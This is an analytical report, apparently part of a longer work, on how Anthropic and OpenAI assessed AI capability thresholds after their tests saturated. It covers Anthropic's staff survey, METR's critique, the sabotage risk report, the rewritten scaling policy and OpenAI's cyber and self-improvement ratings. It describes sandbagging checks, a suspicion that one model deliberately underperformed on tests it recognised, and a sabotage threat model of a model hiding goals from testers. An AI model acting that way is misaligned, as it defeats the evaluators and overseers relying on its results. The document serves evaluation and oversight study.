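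## Can a staff survey replace maxed-out tests of AI research ability?

Anthropic could still turn to uplift trials and red-teaming when its biology tests saturated, but it had no such trials for AI research. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Its claim that the model had not crossed the threshold therefore rested on the opinions of people who had worked with the model, not on component tests or end-to-end tasks.

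### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked members of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level (L4) researcher in their own area of work. Respondents had to say whether this was more than 50% likely, given three months of improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding.

| First answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Unlikely, even with three months of improvements | 11 |
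| Likely with those improvements | 3 |
| Already possible with existing tools | 2 |

Five of the 16 (31%) first placed the model at the threshold or within three months of it. Several of the five had given other answers that fitted poorly with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or giving very low estimates of how much it sped up their own work. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In its final count, none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

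In their comments, respondents said the model sometimes finished a week of L4 work in less than a day with some guidance. But they also said it overlooked consequences of its changes that no test covered, struggled to revise a plan when it received new information, and lost track of context in large codebases. It could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself or weigh the organisation's priorities, they said. Estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, a doubling.

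Several respondents thought Claude Opus 4.6 already had enough "raw power" for the job and mainly lacked context, tools and scaffolding, which would take significant effort to supply. Anthropic acknowledged that some felt a sufficiently powerful scaffold would already bring the model to the threshold. The count of zero therefore depended partly on how much scaffolding each person thought the company could build in three months.

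### Why Anthropic chose a survey

Anthropic argued that measuring the model's effect on the company's own research could be more efficient, and ultimately more accurate, than building another fixed set of tasks. This is a reasonable argument for a threshold that describes a whole job, because employees see the model deal with unclear instructions and changing plans, which short, automatically graded tasks mostly leave out. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that with question sets saturated, evaluators across the field were turning to either quick surveys of researchers or slow, expensive uplift trials.

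Anthropic's earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models. This time it also recruited from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged that people who use a model less are less able to judge it. The change also makes the surveys hard to compare. The productivity estimates were lower than before, but surveying a broader group could have lowered them even if the model had improved.

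Anthropic also looked at how its staff used Claude Code, its programming tool, and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. In principle, this is stronger evidence of inability than an opinion, because a model that regularly fails ordinary parts of a job can't fully automate it. But the system card gives no count or description of these tasks, so readers can't judge how serious the failures were.

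Anthropic admitted that the resulting case was "more tenuous than for any previous model". It described a "gray zone" in which the distance to the threshold was unclear, and it saw a high probability that models in the near future could cross the threshold. It therefore also prepared the report on sabotage risks that the policy would have required if the model had crossed it.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, said that relying on a survey went against the spirit of Anthropic's original policy. He thought the original commitments would probably have required a pause in development. Mowshowitz agreed that the company had not honoured the spirit of its commitments, but he basically accepted its conclusion. The model was only slightly past some of the automated thresholds and short of others, which he took to mean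 that it was close to the threshold but not there yet. His reading relies on the same tests that Anthropic had stopped using as evidence.

### What "unlikely" meant

The survey soon had to support a broader claim. In February 2026, Anthropic published the *Risk Report* (2026), its first assessment of all its models together under its rewritten policy. The report rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research and development (R&D) as very low, because Claude Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key fields, including energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

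In May, METR (2026) published two versions of an outside review of that argument. The original covers the report as Anthropic first issued it. The updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR graded each objection by its effect on the report's conclusion. A significant issue adds meaningful uncertainty without overturning the conclusion, and a minor issue is very unlikely to change it.

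| METR's objection | Grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer covered every probability below 50% | Significant |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Ruling out full automation does not rule out dramatic acceleration | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant (original version only) |
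| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The title and wording of the survey could discourage high answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |

The most damaging objection is that the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had shared the questionnaire with METR, which found that the most sceptical option for the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would both have chosen it. If all 16 had put the chance at 30%, Anthropic would still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though they all saw a real possibility that it did.

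Mowshowitz made the same point more bluntly, arguing that a company has to rule a threshold out, not just call it unlikely. In his view, an employee's estimate of even a 10% chance is a reason to apply the stronger safeguards. METR suggested that Anthropic could add an option such as "very unlikely", for chances below 1%, or let people enter any percentage.

The question was cautious in one respect, because it covered the model after three months of improvement as well as the model as it stood. But the questionnaire specified "modest" improvements to scaffolding, and the *Risk Report* omitted that word. METR noted that the omission slightly overstated the result, since respondents had ruled out less than readers would think.

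### The five who changed their answers

Anthropic had a reason to question people whose answers seemed inconsistent, but that applied to several of the five, not all of them. The company also did not go back to the eleven who had called replacement unlikely. Some of them may have misread the question too, for example by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic intended. Because Anthropic rechecked only yes answers, its follow-up could lower the number of yes answers but not raise it.

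METR considered this a minor problem. It warned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Mowshowitz was more suspicious and asked whether Anthropic had in effect reminded the five how important it was not to answer yes.

METR also learned that one of the five had never directly said the model was below the threshold. Anthropic had explained in correspondence that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer the question directly.

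The table shows how much these conversations affect the strength of the survey evidence. It compares the first answers with the count after the follow-up, leaving out the person who never answered directly. It assumes that 10% of staff would say yes about a model below the threshold, because a few people misread the question or are unusually optimistic. The likelihood ratio of the survey result then depends on what share would say yes about a model above the threshold.

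| Share of staff who would say yes about a model above the threshold | Likelihood ratio of the first answers (5 yes out of 16) | Likelihood ratio after the follow-up (0 yes out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9 | 0.00015 |
| 20% | 8.8 | 0.17 |

A reviewer who starts with a 20% suspicion that the model is above the threshold would raise it to 55% or 69% based on the first answers. Based on the revised answers, it would instead fall to almost zero in the 50% case and to about 4% in the 20% case. The survey therefore supports opposite conclusions before and after a handful of private conversations that nobody outside Anthropic has seen in full.

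The lower row may be more realistic. Mowshowitz did not think it reasonable to assume that the first model to cross the threshold would get many answers above 50%. Even the 4% figure is optimistic, because the calculation treats the answers as independent. Colleagues who share tools, projects and opinions tend to make the same mistakes, so their fifteen answers carry less information than fifteen independent ones.

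Anthropic had also not decided beforehand how many yes answers would change its conclusion. It said only that it would expect a model at AI R&D-4 to receive many, across most or all of the company's research areas. Mowshowitz wondered how many yes answers would have forced Anthropic to change its conclusion, and whether it would have taken more than one.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had used a definite rule, under which the survey would rule out the threshold if most respondents thought the model could not automate a junior researcher's job and most put its productivity gain below threefold. The first answers about Claude Opus 4.6 would probably have satisfied that rule without any follow-up, since 11 of 16 respondents called replacement unlikely and the median gain was twofold. The rule therefore provides little assurance, because a model can satisfy it even when almost a third of respondents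 think the model is at or near the threshold.

### Whether staff can judge the model

Better answer options would not help much if employees can't judge what a model can do. METR had run randomised trials of how AI tools affect software developers' productivity, which left it sceptical that people give well-calibrated answers to surveys about AI's effects on their work. It especially doubted that employees could estimate the best performance anyone could get from a model they had hardly used.

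It is unclear what experience respondents had with the model. Anthropic noted that the answers were based partly on use of versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that came before the final one. METR recommended that future surveys describe what access participants had to the model and for how long.

Respondents' knowledge of better scaffolds could matter just as much. Mowshowitz hoped that everyone who gave an opinion knew about the experimental scaffold behind the model's best kernel result. A respondent who did not know about it might underestimate what three months of work on tools could achieve.

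The survey's wording could also have influenced employees' answers. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening described it as one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities that a drop-in L4 would have but "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, but worried that such phrases would steer employees towards lower estimates and recommended neutral wording.

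The survey's wide answer ranges are probably a more important weakness than its small sample, though the small sample is easier to notice. By the same calculation as for the uplift trials, no yes answers among 15 people is compatible with up to about 18% of all technical staff saying yes. Surveying 200 people would narrow that range. But if they all chose an option that covers everything from 0% to 50%, Anthropic still wouldn't know where between 0% and 50% their views fell. METR's grades reflect the same priorities.

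### Acceleration without full automation

Even if every employee was right that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, it would take two more steps to conclude that automated R&D posed very little risk.

The first step is from full automation to acceleration. One of Anthropic's concerns was that AI could speed up AI research so much that other risks would grow quickly. METR objected that this could happen while people still had an essential role. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become massively faster even if humans still chose the overall direction. For example, a ten-week project might have nine weeks of execution and one week of deciding what to do. If AI cuts the execution to one week, the project takes two weeks and is five times as fast, although AI has not fully replaced any researcher.

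Anthropic's recommendations for the industry already covered this case by describing models that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. The *Risk Report* contained some evidence about acceleration. Anthropic tracked how much extra computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one, and estimated that progress had been relatively steady for about a year. But it called the work early-stage and had low confidence in the estimate. The survey was more prominent, and its crucial question was about replacement.

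The second step is to generalize from AI research to other fields. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for automation in fields such as weapons development because it understands AI research best. METR thought this assumption was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it. Such an argument could draw on comparisons of models with human experts in several fields, uplift trials, or reports from specialists who had tried to automate their own work. METR did not investigate the question deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

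### The evidence that persuaded METR

METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show this. If it had been able to use only that evidence, it said, it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion. It relied substantially on evidence from elsewhere:

- **METR's own measurements:** It had estimated time horizons for several Claude models, including Opus 4.6. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR also drew on early results from another test, MirrorCode.
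- **Public use:** Claude Opus 4.6 had been available for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a risk-relevant scientific field.

The evidence from public use is persuasive about Claude Opus 4.6, but it isn't available when a developer decides whether to release a model. It also helps little with models that a company uses only internally, which could accelerate research before outsiders know they exist. Time horizons are available earlier, but they come from software tasks and can saturate like the tests they would replace. Painter noted in February that METR's agent tests had not yet saturated, although the wide uncertainty in the time-horizon estimates showed that measurement was falling behind the models.

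Anthropic also gave METR unpublished information, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR said this was meaningful further evidence of low risk, but that it still needed the outside evidence. Readers of the *Risk Report* therefore lacked some existing material that would have strengthened the public case.

METR conducted the review under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information before publication, though it removed nothing. Because the process was a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR could say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so the public would have known about a veto even without seeing the findings. METR wants future agreements to let a developer redact information but not block a review.

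METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the *Risk Report*. One would state that a respondent never directly answered the key question, and the other would restore the word "modest". These corrections would make the account of the survey accurate without making the survey stronger evidence. To strengthen the evidence, METR recommended changes to future surveys and additional evidence that could give earlier warning, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and in spending on inputs to AI research.

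### What Anthropic relied on after the survey

Anthropic surveyed its staff again for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model in April 2026, before METR had finished its review. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, one of 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. *Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary of the same system card, reports that Anthropic still judged the model below its threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

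Mowshowitz repeated his objection to this kind of reasoning in *Claude Mythos The System Card*. He agreed that the results were consistent with a model that could not replace an L4 researcher. But he argued that they could also be consistent with a model that could, and that ruling this out requires evidence that would be unlikely if the model had that ability.

#### Productivity and progress

By then Anthropic had replaced AI R&D-4 with its Automated R&D threshold, which concerns the whole research staff and the overall pace of AI progress. A survey question about entry-level staff was no longer enough to determine whether a model had reached the threshold, and productivity estimates became more important.

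Staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic argued that this did not mean progress was twice as fast, because extra work brings diminishing returns. Bottlenecks can also limit the gain. If people spend 60% of a project working and 40% waiting for experiments to run, working four times as fast cuts the project to 55% of its original length, which makes it only about 1.8 times as fast.

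*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic for saying so little about the fourfold figure. Redwood considered the figure almost the only direct public evidence of how much Mythos was accelerating research. It asked for the exact survey question and how long people had spent answering it, and it wanted Anthropic to say so if the company thought the survey was low-effort or not very meaningful. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the fourfold gain is an alarming measurement or a rough guess.

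#### A trend line instead of a threshold

Anthropic also measures the overall pace of progress with its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI. The index uses item response theory to combine many benchmark results into one score per model, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed at 130. Anthropic fits a line through its leading models' scores over time and checks whether the scores of newer ones rise faster.

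*Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary, reports that the trend became 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep with that model, and that Anthropic attributed the change to human research. Claude Opus 4.7 then returned to the earlier trend. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's figures, which place Opus 4.7 about one point above a trend of 13.6 points a year. The commenter concluded that Mythos Preview had probably not accelerated research enough to improve the Opus models. This is weak evidence because Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's strongest model, so its return to the earlier trend does not show that progress at the frontier has stopped accelerating.

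Anthropic calculated a score of 162.1 for Claude Opus 5, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. Claude Mythos 5 had scored 161.3, so the two scores are statistically indistinguishable. Claude Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the earlier trend, but Anthropic did not interpret this as further acceleration and called the evidence inconclusive.

The interval for Claude Opus 5 is about as wide as eight months of progress on the earlier trend, so the index can easily miss a recent change in pace. It also can't identify the cause of a change, although Anthropic's threshold depends on whether automation is a likely cause. The index measures finished models, which reflect research done some time before, whereas METR had asked for indicators that give earlier warning.

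#### From a survey to general experience

Anthropic said the most significant factor in its assessment of Claude Opus 5 was its staff's own experience. They had used the model extensively in daily research and engineering before its release, and it did not seem close to replacing them, "especially relatively senior ones". Anthropic published no survey count with this conclusion, so the evidence was harder to check than in February, when readers had a question, 16 answers and a description of the follow-up.

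The evidence on acceleration had improved somewhat. Anthropic combined productivity estimates with records of how much of its research used AI assistance. It concluded that AI was speeding up its work meaningfully but had not caused a sustained doubling of the overall pace of progress. The gains were mostly in engineering, with smaller gains in research judgement. METR had warned that this division of labour could produce dangerous acceleration. Anthropic would have expected internal use to jump if Claude Opus 5 had a large practical advantage, but it saw no jump when the model arrived. It published only some of these measures, citing competition.

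In its next Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated R&D from "very low" to "low". The trading platform Webull reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its production software. Anthropic still did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident because its most concrete tests were saturating. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the same report, adds that model capabilities had been growing faster than linearly without meeting the policy's definition of a doubling.

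The August report also covered an internal model that outsiders could not examine. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model appeared to be stronger than Mythos, and Anthropic did not plan to release it. There would therefore be no evidence from public use, which had helped to persuade METR about Claude Opus 4.6. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body that can request an external review of the report, had not done so, and he recommended that it request one next time.

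## What have developers done when they could no longer rule a threshold out?

In August 2026, Anthropic could express its growing doubt about automated research by raising a risk rating from "very low" to "low". Its earlier policy required it either to show that a model was far enough below a threshold or to apply the next set of safeguards, and saturated tests could not establish whether a model was far enough below.

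Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to this problem in four ways, which differ in what they change.

| Response | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring tests | The evidence that readers see | Anthropic's omission of saturated biology tests for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Precaution | The safeguards on the model | Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's High ratings |
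| Meeting the next tier's duty early | What the developer has to prove about ability | Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Rewriting the framework | The rule that connects ability to safeguards | Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |

Anthropic had used all four by the end of February 2026.

### Retiring the tests

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic left out the biology tests that had saturated on the previous model, because they could neither rule a threshold out nor rule it in. It still published the scores on its AI research tests "for completeness", but said it would probably discontinue those tests.

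Retirement stops readers from mistaking high scores for support of a safety conclusion, and it saves staff time.

But dropping a saturated suite also removes useful information. Anthropic's first AI research suite included a compiler task and a hard forecasting task on which Claude Opus 4.6 still fell short of the bar. If Anthropic drops the whole suite, nobody outside the company can see when a later model passes those two. Other developers could still use a retired test to rule out a threshold for weaker models, but readers could compare those models with Anthropic's only if Anthropic kept publishing its own scores.

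Developers can also use a retired test to look for problems in their testing. If a strong model suddenly did badly on easy questions, the likely explanations would be refusals, a software fault, or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Anthropic used LAB-Bench this way after apparently dropping it from the weapons tests. Its researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and, separately, those linked to refusal, then ran two parts of LAB-Bench to see whether hidden skill appeared. Scores stayed about the same, so they found no evidence of sandbagging.

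Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, with a harder one based on longer conversations. It also ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the new test so readers could still see the trend. The test measures safeguards rather than dangerous skills, but the same approach would work for a set of biology tests if developers retested older models.

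### Acting as though the model had crossed the threshold

In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 although it had not established that the model had crossed CBRN-3, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. OpenAI followed in July by treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, and in March it did the same for GPT-5.4, because it could no longer rule that level out.

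Precaution works because a developer can make a reasonable decision without the information that a saturated test has stopped providing. Let p be the probability that the model is past the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the harm they would prevent if the model really is past it. The safeguards are worth having when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

If the harm prevented would be 20 times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should apply them whenever p is above 5%. In the earlier biology quiz example, the reviewer's 0.6% after an informative failure would not justify the safeguards. The 21% after an uninformative pass is a poor measurement, but it is far enough above 5% to justify them.

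Under this calculation, precaution depends on having safeguards whose burden is small compared with the harm. Anthropic reported that ASL-3 met both conditions because it could apply the protections on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

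The company had also narrowed the standard shortly beforehand. A policy update of 14 May 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which records earlier changes, justifies this on the grounds that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a few employees capable of theft make little difference to it. The argument is plausible, but because the standard can change, "we applied the next level of safeguards" can describe a somewhat different level from one month to the next.

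Precaution has two further drawbacks. If the model is below the threshold, legitimate biologists face unnecessary restrictions, although Anthropic exempts some trusted users. The rating also becomes harder to interpret, because High may mean that a model has the ability or only that its developer could not rule it out. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, but found that such uncertainty, though reason enough to protect its own model, made for "a weak external case".

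### Meeting the next duty without conceding the threshold

Anthropic found a way to comply with its policy on AI research whether or not Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It already had the ASL-3 security required at that threshold, so it only needed to supply the affirmative case, a written argument about the risks from a model pursuing unintended goals.

When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a report meeting this requirement for every later, more capable frontier model. It said it did not want its compliance to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities", and compared the decision to its precaution over Claude Opus 4. The promise did not extend to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic did not class as a frontier model.

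Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, a few days after releasing the model. Sabotage here means a model with wide access inside an organisation tampering with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The company judged the risk "very low but not negligible" but still maintained that the model had not crossed AI R&D-4.

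This was a sensible response to a survey of 16 employees whose result could have gone either way. Even if the survey was wrong, Anthropic had done what its policy required. It had also given readers an argument to examine, rather than just a judgement that the model had not reached a threshold.

The report still relied on claims of inability, however. Anthropic argued in part that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its testers and had limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans. These claims replaced an earlier claim of inability, about doing a researcher's job, but they also need tests, which can saturate.

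The approach also depended on Anthropic knowing how to meet the next requirement. The company could not do the same for CBRN-4 because it had never specified the ASL-4 safeguards it expected to need there, so in biology it still had to argue that the model fell short of the threshold.

### Rewriting the framework

Two weeks after the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced the policy that had required it. Anthropic had already weakened the link between test scores and safeguards once, in October 2024. The first version of the policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance and on a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. The October 2024 version dropped both and asked instead for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that evaluation science was too immature to determine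 how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 (Version 3.0). The first was a "zone of ambiguity", in which quick biology tests could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the study ended. The other two reasons were a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty, for any company acting alone, of achieving the safeguards at the higher levels.

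Saturation was therefore one of several causes of the new approach, and perhaps not the main one. In the policy itself, Anthropic attributed the approach to a collective action problem. It worried that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, a worry that better tests would not have removed.

#### What Version 3.0 changed

The new policy still has capability thresholds, but it changes how much follows from crossing one. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take whatever others do and, separately, more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry.

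Anthropic replaced CBRN-4 with a threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. At that threshold, it commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 that cover more kinds of use, and to advising policymakers on how to detect and respond to the threat. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not exploit or steal a model. Wrongly concluding that a model had not reached the threshold would have meant missing a whole level of safeguards under the old policy, but it matters less under the new one because most of what Anthropic promises at the higher threshold is already in place.

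The other main change is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models, and internal ones that add significant risk. Anthropic has to explain how the models' abilities, the possible routes to harm and the safeguards fit together, estimate the remaining risk, and say whether the benefits justify it. This lets the company describe a model's risk as low but rising, which it could not do by reporting only whether the model had crossed a threshold.

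Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. It now commits to delaying a model only in specific circumstances, mainly when it has a clear lead in highly capable models or when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

#### Defenders and critics

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could have forced it into very costly safeguards or a pause. Their first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative, mainly because it dropped the pause commitment, but they came round after a closer reading. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and a footnote in the old policy let the company loosen its safeguards if a competitor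 was moving ahead without equivalent ones. They thought it was better to admit the constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep.

They also welcomed the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before release. Their main remaining concern was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important.

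Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is much harsher. He objects that the new policy requires no step before a release. Reports come every three to six months, while new models arrive about every two months, so a review may come too late to matter. For a new public model that is significantly more capable, Anthropic has to publish only a discussion of how the model changes the previous report. He also argues that the older safety levels mattered to outsiders because they constrained the company, which now promises a strong argument and decides for itself what counts as a good one.

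A test with a rule-out bar can produce a result the company did not want, and readers can see when it does. An argument has no such bar unless someone sets one in advance, and Anthropic had not set one for its staff survey. Mowshowitz also cites a commenter's view that a company which can't measure the abilities that would trigger a pause has shown the limits of voluntary self-governance, even if it admits the problem gracefully.

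The defence is stronger on the narrower point that, once its tests were saturated, Anthropic could not have kept the old arrangement working by leaving the text unchanged. It would have had to keep declaring thresholds uncrossed on weak evidence, or apply safeguards it had not defined. A published argument at least lets outsiders find specific faults, as METR did with the company's case on automated research. Their chance to do so depends on outside review, and Anthropic slightly expanded the opportunities for it in April 2026 by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers.

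Besides dropping rules, Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer mentions cyber operations. The old version set no formal cyber threshold but kept cyber operations under active assessment. Anthropic did not explain the change. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may consider a cyber catastrophe unlikely, while Mowshowitz wonders whether it dropped the subject because its models would pass every test. In the same month, OpenAI applied its High safeguards for cybersecurity for the first time.

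### Does precaution only move the problem up one tier?

A developer that cannot rule out the High threshold can, as a precaution, treat the model as High, but it still has to show that the model is not Critical. If the tests for Critical also saturate, the developer again cannot rule out a threshold, now for a more dangerous model.

The pace of events supports this objection. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and nine months later its automated tests for the next biology threshold were largely saturated. OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and had a model at Critical by September.

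| OpenAI model | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical | Not rated High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High |

#### Cybersecurity: a demonstration instead of a failed rule-out

OpenAI did not reach the Critical rating in the way the objection predicts. It defines Critical by what a model can do. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

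Specialists then looked for these abilities directly. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), GPT-6 Astra found unknown weaknesses in a hardened web browser and combined several of them to break out of the browser's protected area and run commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it chained weaknesses together to gain full control from an ordinary account. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra had crossed the threshold. The attacks covered two kinds of software, fewer than the "many" in the threshold's definition, so OpenAI still had to judge how far the results generalised, but it could base that judgement on demonstrated attacks rather than on a high test score.

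The next tier can therefore be easier to assess than the one below if its threshold describes something testers can safely observe. For example, testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer and watch whether it succeeds.

A demonstration can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but, as with red-teaming in biology, how much a search that finds nothing tells us depends on how often such searches detect a capability that is present. A demonstration also gives no early warning, because the dangerous model already exists. OpenAI slowed its development work and, in August, paused one kind of training on the models closest to release for two weeks while it secured its research systems. When it released Astra in September, it limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6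 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also tightened its protections against harmful actions by the model itself, including during internal use.

Critical is the top level of OpenAI's scale, so in cybersecurity the company has no further threshold to rule out, and the scale can't reflect any further increase in capability. Mowshowitz's review of the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that there should perhaps be a higher level to test for. Outside evidence on whether GPT-6.2 Astra was more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra was mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute placed the newer model at the frontier, while Irregular's results showed no improvement. Mowshowitz judged it moderately more capable, but its rating would have been the same either way.

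#### Self-improvement: from "no plausible chance" to High

In March 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.4 had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold in AI self-improvement, the level of a strong mid-career research engineer. GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released that met this threshold. OpenAI said that the model "meets" it, according to Mowshowitz's quotation from the card, which is a firmer statement than its earlier decisions to treat models as High. OpenAI found that a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not meet the threshold.

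The tests could therefore still distinguish two models released together, and OpenAI had better evidence than a failure to rule the threshold out. In the first of two stages, the model had to find the cause of failed OpenAI experiments and write fast low-level code for an OpenAI chip. In the second, it had to speed up the training of a small language model, improve an already trained one within a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems. Mowshowitz thought there were too few tests to give a full picture, but that they were good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

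None of the five appears under the same name among the tests OpenAI used in March. The exercise on failed experiments resembles OpenAI's earlier set of 20 problems, each of which had held up a major project, and the machine-learning competitions are a revised version of an earlier test. Without scores for both models on one unchanged test, readers can't tell how much OpenAI's models improved between a confident "no" and a "yes". Mowshowitz saw a huge jump on the training speed-up task and took it as a sign of how quickly models go from not very helpful to very helpful. If he is right, the gap between High and Critical could also shrink quickly.

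#### Biology: the objection at its most serious

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it was beginning to prepare for a model that would cross the Critical threshold in biology, and was developing four detailed scenarios to guide its safeguards. The evidence about Astra's own capabilities was mixed. OpenAI's harder tests showed slight progress overall, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at devising threats.

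Mowshowitz thought the model probably did not deserve a Critical rating, but he was not confident. He suspected that it had recognised some of the tests and underperformed, because OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in it than in GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a low score would be weak evidence that the model lacks a capability, even on a test that is far from saturated.

The approach that worked for cybersecurity is hardly available in biology, because testers can't safely let a model help someone make a dangerous pathogen to see whether they succeed. They are left with proxies, trials on paper and expert opinion. If a developer treats the lower threshold as crossed as a precaution, it therefore faces the same difficulty at the higher one, although the safeguards for the lower threshold stay in place while it works on that.

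#### The rising price of caution

Whether a developer can take precautions a second time depends on the cost of the next safeguards. In the earlier example, a developer should act once the probability passes 5%. If the next safeguards cost ten times as much and prevent the same harm, the figure rises to 50%, and a 20% suspicion no longer justifies them. If they also prevent ten times as much harm, the figure stays at 5%. The harm probably grows at higher thresholds, but so does the temptation to choose a low estimate of it when the alternative is a pause.

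Anthropic cited an analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states' highest-priority operations is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from government agencies. If a threshold required this level of security, no developer could adopt it as a precaution. The developer would have to stop, argue that its model is below the threshold, or change its policy.

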